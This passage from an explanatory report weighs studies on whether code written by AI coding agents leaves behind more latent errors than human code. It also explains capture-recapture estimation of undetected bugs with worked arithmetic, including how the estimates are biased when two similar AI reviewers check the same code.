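| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

About the same share of problems survives at every age. If developers removed a steady share of the remaining problems every month, far fewer of the oldest would survive. Developers therefore seem to remove most problems quickly or not at all. If so, the total left behind grows with every new commit. This reading is likely but not certain, because the age groups come from different mixes of projects and tools.

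Liu and colleagues also plot the total number of surviving problems, which rises from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 in February 2026. This curve is weaker evidence than it looks. They checked survival only in the latest version of the code, so the curve appears to be a running total of the problems still present in that version, counted by the date they were introduced, and such a total can't fall. It also leaves out the problems that the same AI commits fixed. AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a small net improvement. But they added more mistakes than they removed, and about 1.5 insecure patterns for each one removed.

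The study has no comparison group of human commits, so it can't show that people would have left fewer problems. When two researchers checked a sample by hand, 86 percent of the reported problems were real and 85 percent of the survival results were right. The mistakes that could make a program fail came from only 1,650 commits, about one in 180, so an average per commit would be a poor measure of the risk.

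Agents also introduce problems when they fix bugs. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests from five agents and found new quality problems in code from all of them. Some agents introduced more than others, but most of the difference disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code each had changed.

### Evidence against a build-up

If AI-written code were full of hidden errors, developers should have to undo or repair it more often. Several large studies have looked for this and mostly not found it.

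*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted (undid) pull requests by the agent Codex about half as often as human ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The revert rates for three other agents did not differ from the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that developers reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32 percent lower than for human commits. The census also covered more than 60 million bug fixes, and the previous commit to the same file came from an AI agent less often than the agents' share of all commits would predict. That previous commit did not necessarily cause the bug, and the census shows only associations.

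*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced each bug back to the commit that introduced it and found no link between agents' contributions and a higher risk of defects.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long AI-written lines last before someone changes them. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. Developers did not change agents' lines sooner than human lines in the same projects, and the agents' lines lasted longer when every pull request counted equally. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the changes to agents' code and 32.5 percent of the changes to human code.

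A rival study by Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed corrective changes about 1.5 times as often as human code, though developers changed both about equally often overall. In response, the first group ran 88 versions of the analysis on its own data to test how far such results depend on the method (*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, 2026). For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost no version showed people changing the code sooner. For Devin, 15 of 22 versions did when the analysis treated every line as independent. When it allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce. The group also found that the result on corrective changes depends on how researchers identify corrections. Keyword rules agreed poorly with people's judgments, while AI models agreed with people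 about as well as two people agree with each other.

At the company that He and colleagues followed, the share of undone changes fell slightly. Developers who had merged a change marked as AI-written were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer was making about 1.8 times as many pull requests and 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI. If most of those fixes removed old errors, the outflow may have grown faster than the inflow, and the stock of latent errors may even have shrunk. But the increase could also mean that the new code was bringing in more errors to fix. The researchers had no data to distinguish these cases, and part of the rise in bug fixes may only reflect the clearer titles that AI tools write.

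These studies are good evidence that code from most agents is no worse, change for change, than human code. But the build-up of errors also depends on the number of changes. If a company merges 3.1 times as many changes, its error rate per change has to fall by about two thirds to keep the number of new errors from rising. The largest improvement in the studies above, for Codex, is a reduction in reverts of about half, and reverts are only a rough guide to errors. Whether the stock of latent errors grows also depends on how many more errors people and tools find, which nobody has measured directly.

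### Why a steady count of bugs found says little

Teams usually count the bugs they find, because each leaves a report. That count is the outflow from the stock of latent errors, and it depends on two things:

errors found in a week = latent errors × chance of finding each one that week

A team finds 12 errors a week whether it has 600 latent errors and a 2 percent weekly chance of finding each, or 1,200 and a 1 percent chance. The invented team's chart of errors found stays flat at 12 for all 26 weeks, both before and after it adopted better agents, while the stock of latent errors grows by 208 in one case and 312 in the other.

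A flat bug count is reassuring only if people are looking as hard as before. At the company with the 802 developers, reviewers were commenting on a much smaller share of changes, so they may have become less likely to find errors. An increase is also ambiguous, since a team that finds 24 bugs instead of 12 may have twice as many errors or twice as many testers. Revert counts have the same problem, because developers undo a change only after they notice something wrong.

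Recording the effort spent on testing helps a team judge whether undetected errors are accumulating. If the team tests for the same number of hours each week, with the same methods, and finds more errors, the stock of undetected errors has probably grown. Finding fewer is less informative, because testers tend to find the easy errors first.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Two people who review the same code separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

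Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If that reviewer finds two thirds of all errors, the 20 errors are two thirds of the total, and the total is 30. In general,

total errors = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds ÷ finds in common

which here is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

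The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With 8 errors in common, it would be 37.5 errors in total, with about 10 unfound. With 12 in common, it would be 25, with 2 unfound. An estimate of 5 unfound errors therefore means probably a few, possibly ten.

Reviewers usually see only part of the code. If they reviewed a random tenth of the merged changes, and that tenth contained 30 latent errors before the review, then the merged changes contained about 300 in total. The reviewers found 25, so about 275 remain latent. Five of these are in the part they reviewed, and the other 270 or so, which matter more than the 25 they found, are in code that nobody checked.

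The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find, but some errors are harder to find than others. If both reviewers catch the easy errors, such as a missing variable, and miss the hard ones, such as a contract rule that the program ignores, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Suppose the code in the example also contained 20 errors that neither reviewer could see. The lists and the estimate of 30 would be the same, but 25 errors would remain unfound instead of 5.

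Two similar AI reviewers are likely to have this problem. If they had found 14 of the same errors instead of 10, the formula would estimate a total of 21.4 errors when they had found 21 between them, and the code would seem almost free of other errors. Direct evidence on code is scarce, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by AI systems and by scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9 percent of cases, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers.

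A person and an AI reviewer make a more varied pair, but they can produce the opposite error. If each looks for a different kind of error, their lists hardly overlap and the formula gives a total that is far too high. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files for agents. AI reviewers commented much more often on formatting, and human reviewers on what was missing. Where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases.

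With no finds in common, it fails completely, because it divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a correction, named after Chapman, that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

total errors = (first finds + 1) × (second finds + 1) ÷ (finds in common + 1) − 1

For the example this gives 29.5, close to 30. In that paper's own case, one reviewer found no errors and the other found 12, and the corrected formula gives a total of 12, which would mean none were left undetected. But a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about what the other one missed, so the estimate is not trustworthy even though the correction makes it possible to calculate.

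A team can also test its reviewer on known defects. If the reviewer catches a third of them and then reports 20 errors in new code, the estimated total in the new code is about 60. This estimate is again probably too low, because known defects are the ones somebody managed to find. In *CR-Bench-v2*, an AI model had also removed the cases it judged undetectable, probably leaving defects that are easier to catch. A high share of useful comments doesn't show that a reviewer catches most defects. In the same benchmark, 78 percent of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known defects.

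Since each method is biased, the trend is more informative than any single figure. Every three months, a team could have the same two reviewers check a new random sample of the same size, preferably a person and an AI tool that the person doesn't consult. If the reviewers keep missing the same kinds of error, the estimates will be wrong by a similar proportion each time, and a doubling will still show. When the AI tool's maker updates the model, the team should run the old and new versions on the same sample before comparing new results with earlier ones.
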